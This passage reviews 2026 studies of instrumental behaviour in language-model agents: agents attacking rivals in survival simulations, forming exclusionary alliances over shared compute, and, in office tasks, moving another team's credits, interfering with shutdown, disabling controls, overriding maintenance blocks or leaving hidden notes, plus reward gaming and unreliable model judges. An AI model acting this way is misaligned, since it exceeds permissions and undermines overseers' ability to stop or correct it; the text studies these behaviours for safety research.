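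The behaviour also depended on the prompt's wording. When the researchers added a sentence telling each agent that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate stayed at 50%. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's original aggression may have reflected a real survival instinct rather than strategic play. But GPT-4o may have been acting out whatever situation the prompt described. With six trials per condition, a gap as wide as GPT-4o's would also arise by chance about one time in twelve.

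In longer simulations with plenty of food, GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stopped moving once they had ample energy and the population had reached its limit. GPT-4o agents kept exploring, but exploration alone doesn't show that they were hoarding resources.

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, instructed their agents to stay active and gather energy. In one condition each agent had to maximise its own energy, and in the other the group's total. The agents ran on five small models and paid for every word fragment, or token, they generated:

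C = k × T × S^α

T is the number of tokens and S is the size of the model. With the study's settings (k = 0.015 and α = 0.5), a model of size 4 loses about 30 units for a 1,000-token answer, and a model of size 9 loses about 45. A correct answer earns 200 units on an easy question and 800 on a hard one.

Gathering energy was the assigned goal, so it is not evidence of instrumental goals. How agents treated their rivals is more informative. When the researchers added an easy way to sabotage rivals, agents rarely used it, though in the competitive condition they sometimes gave other agents self-serving advice. Under the shared goal, agents donated energy to revive others, and sometimes did not survive as a result. So some models will leave a destructive action unused even when their instructions favour self-interest, though these models were much smaller than GPT-4o and faced different pressure.

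### Coding agents that share one machine

In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), agents need the scarce resource only to do an ordinary job. Five agents each have to rebuild a computer program from its documentation and a runnable copy. They have to run the program to learn what it does, but they share a single machine. They bid for time on it with a limited budget of credits and can negotiate in private messages.

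The researchers told agents to rely mainly on bids and didn't mention alliances. Agents running on Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 formed them anyway, in 10% to 27% of negotiating rounds, while agents running on the four older or smaller models formed none. Some allied agents shut others out by giving a partner the slot when a rival had an equally good claim. This happened in 6% of rounds for GLM-5.2, 3% for Kimi K3 and 2% for Opus 5. When the researchers removed GLM-5.3's memory of earlier rounds, its alliances disappeared, as one would expect if agents formed them with future rounds in mind.

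The environment is a weaker test of hoarding, because its designers capped the length of each slot so that no agent could monopolise the machine. But agents did reach points where more machine time was no longer useful. In the third of four successive tasks, GLM-5.3 agents close to their deadlines bid 70 credits on average, compared with 225 for agents with more time. One agent bid nothing because it could no longer use the slot. The key-collecting agents in the maze experiments, by contrast, kept collecting keys past that point. In 8% of GLM-5.2's rounds, though, at least one coding agent demanded to go first because its deadline had already passed, when no slot could help it.

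A head start didn't give GLM-5.3 lasting control. An agent with 500 extra credits won the first slot in 45% of rounds while most of its budget remained, but in only 11% when less than a third was left. An equal share would have been 20%. Kumar and colleagues found that the advantage lasted longer for some other models.

In all three simulations, the models' networks stay fixed and agents learn only from notes and memories. The results therefore show how models already behave when they compete, unlike hide-and-seek, where agents learned their behaviour by competing. Outside simulations, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked, which isn't resource-seeking.

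### Shortcuts in ordinary office work

A model in a simulated contest could guess that the researchers expect it to compete. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to avoid such hints. Their agents work at a computer terminal on seven routine jobs, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut. The prompt describes the job but not the shortcut, which agents can discover in the files, logs and tools around them. A program checks what changed on the computer to determine whether the agent took the shortcut.

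| Job | Shortcut | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Cover a shortfall in cloud credits | Move credits from another team | Resources |
| Get a financial ledger through an audit | Transfer funds into a restricted reserve | Resources |
| Submit a computing job by a deadline | Use an account with higher privileges | Resources |
| Finish an analysis before the computer is decommissioned | Interfere with the shutdown | Shutdown |
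| Save a training run from a cost cut | Disable the controls that will stop it | Shutdown |
| Roll out a software update | Override a maintenance block | Oversight |
| Resolve support tickets | Leave hidden notes for later sessions | Continuity |

The researchers ran eight versions of each job three times, giving 168 samples per model and 1,680 across the ten models. Agents took the shortcut in 86 samples (5.1%), including two that the researchers added by hand after reviewing them. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate, 17.3%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 16.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. The other six models accounted for 29 cases together, and none had a rate above 6.5%.

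The cloud-credit, decommissioning and software-update jobs produced 73 of the 86 cases. The other four jobs, which include two of the three about resources, produced 13. Models that took credits from another team evidently didn't have a general habit of misusing any resource they could reach.

Comparing the versions of each job shows when the models tended to take the shortcut. Each version has 210 samples. The counts below are adjusted in the same way, and some are calculated from the differences the paper reports.

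| Version | Samples with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route open | 4 |
| Same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| Policy on the shortcut vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route blocked | 37 |

The headline rate includes 18 samples in which policy allowed the shortcut. In the four versions that clearly forbade it and left the approved route open, agents took it in 17 of 840 samples, about 2%. They took it far more often when it was the only way to finish.

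The models almost never took the shortcut when it was permitted but useless, so they weren't transferring credits out of habit. This test differs slightly from the one the key collectors failed, because nothing suggests that these models were rewarded for such transfers in training.

Models also tended to take only what the job required. In one blocked version of the cloud-credit job, an agent running on GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and moved exactly 500 from another team. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. A separate review of the 86 cases found clear evidence in 83 that the agent took a shortcut to get the job done. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the approved route first.

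A follow-up tested the two Gemini models on the three jobs that produced most of the cases. A reminder of the policy reduced shortcuts from 13 of 18 samples to 4 of 18. An explicit rule in the prompt did the same, and so did an approved way to report the obstacle. The models may have treated the instruction to finish the job as more important than the rules.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is measurable but rare, and they found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. They add that the behaviour doesn't by itself confirm the instrumental convergence thesis. The jobs were short and involved no other agents. Only 11 transcripts clearly mention that the job might be a test, but models may suspect one without writing it down.

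### Does reinforcement learning create the tendency?

If training for reward makes models seek instrumental goals, the tendency should grow as that training continues. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released saved copies from many points in training. The developers had trained it on example answers, then on comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding.

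The researchers gave 16 copies the same 76 prompts from the InstrumentalEval test. The prompts cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned and deception. No category specifically covers acquiring resources. A second model, GPT-4o, scores each answer from 0 to 1 for signs of the behaviour being tested. The *instrumental rate* is the share of answers that score at least 0.5.

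Before reinforcement learning began, the rate rose from 25.0% after training on examples to 38.2% after training on comparisons. It peaked at 46.1% at step 200 of reinforcement learning and fell to 11.8% in the final model. The peak may be partly noise, because the rate was 34.2% at step 175 and 38.2% at step 275. A larger model in the same family went from 35.5% after training on examples to 22.4% at the end, but the researchers didn't test the versions in between.

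This is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning steadily adds instrumental goals whatever the task. It is weaker evidence about the mechanism that Ngo and colleagues propose, in which training repeatedly rewards acquiring resources, because a model can earn reward for a correct proof without acquiring anything. To test that mechanism, researchers would need to compare copies of a model saved during training on tasks where money, access or computing time helps.

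*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies a different problem, in which models earn high reward without doing what the designers wanted, but it suggests how reinforcement learning could reinforce a bad strategy. In small grid worlds, language models often gamed the reward before any training on the task. Reinforcement learning didn't correct this, because the models settled on strategies that already earned reward before they discovered the safe one.

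### The trouble with model judges

InstrumentalEval measures what a model writes, and some of its prompts invite the answers it counts. One prompt asks the model to include steps that humans might not notice, so a model that answers with a covert plan could be following instructions. Alparslan and colleagues checked whether this kind of wording explained the rise and fall and found that it didn't, at least in their linear analyses.

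All of that study's results also depend on GPT-4o's judgement. When Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same answers, the two judges agreed 69% of the time on average, 55% at step 200 and 88% for the final model. The researchers think the last figure suggests that the final model's answers are easier to classify.

The simplest explanation of their figures, though a less reassuring one, is that Gemini scored nearly every answer at or close to zero, either because it saw no instrumental behaviour or because something went wrong in the scoring. For the final model, the 88.16% agreement is exactly 100% minus GPT-4o's instrumental rate of 11.84%. The same relation holds exactly at most of the other stages and to within four percentage points at the rest. The average gap between the judges' scores also equals GPT-4o's average score for both the first copy and the final model. On this explanation, agreement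 would have risen at the end only because GPT-4o flagged fewer answers, and Gemini would have found neither the rise nor the fall in instrumental behaviour that GPT-4o did.

Alparslan and colleagues recommend checking a sample of answers by hand. This would show which judge was more accurate. The alliance and exclusion figures in Kumar and colleagues also come from model judges, so they need the same check. A program that checks the computer's state removes the need for a model judge, but it also makes mistakes. In *Instrumental Choices*, the program appears to have counted two harmless read commands as attempts to alter a file.
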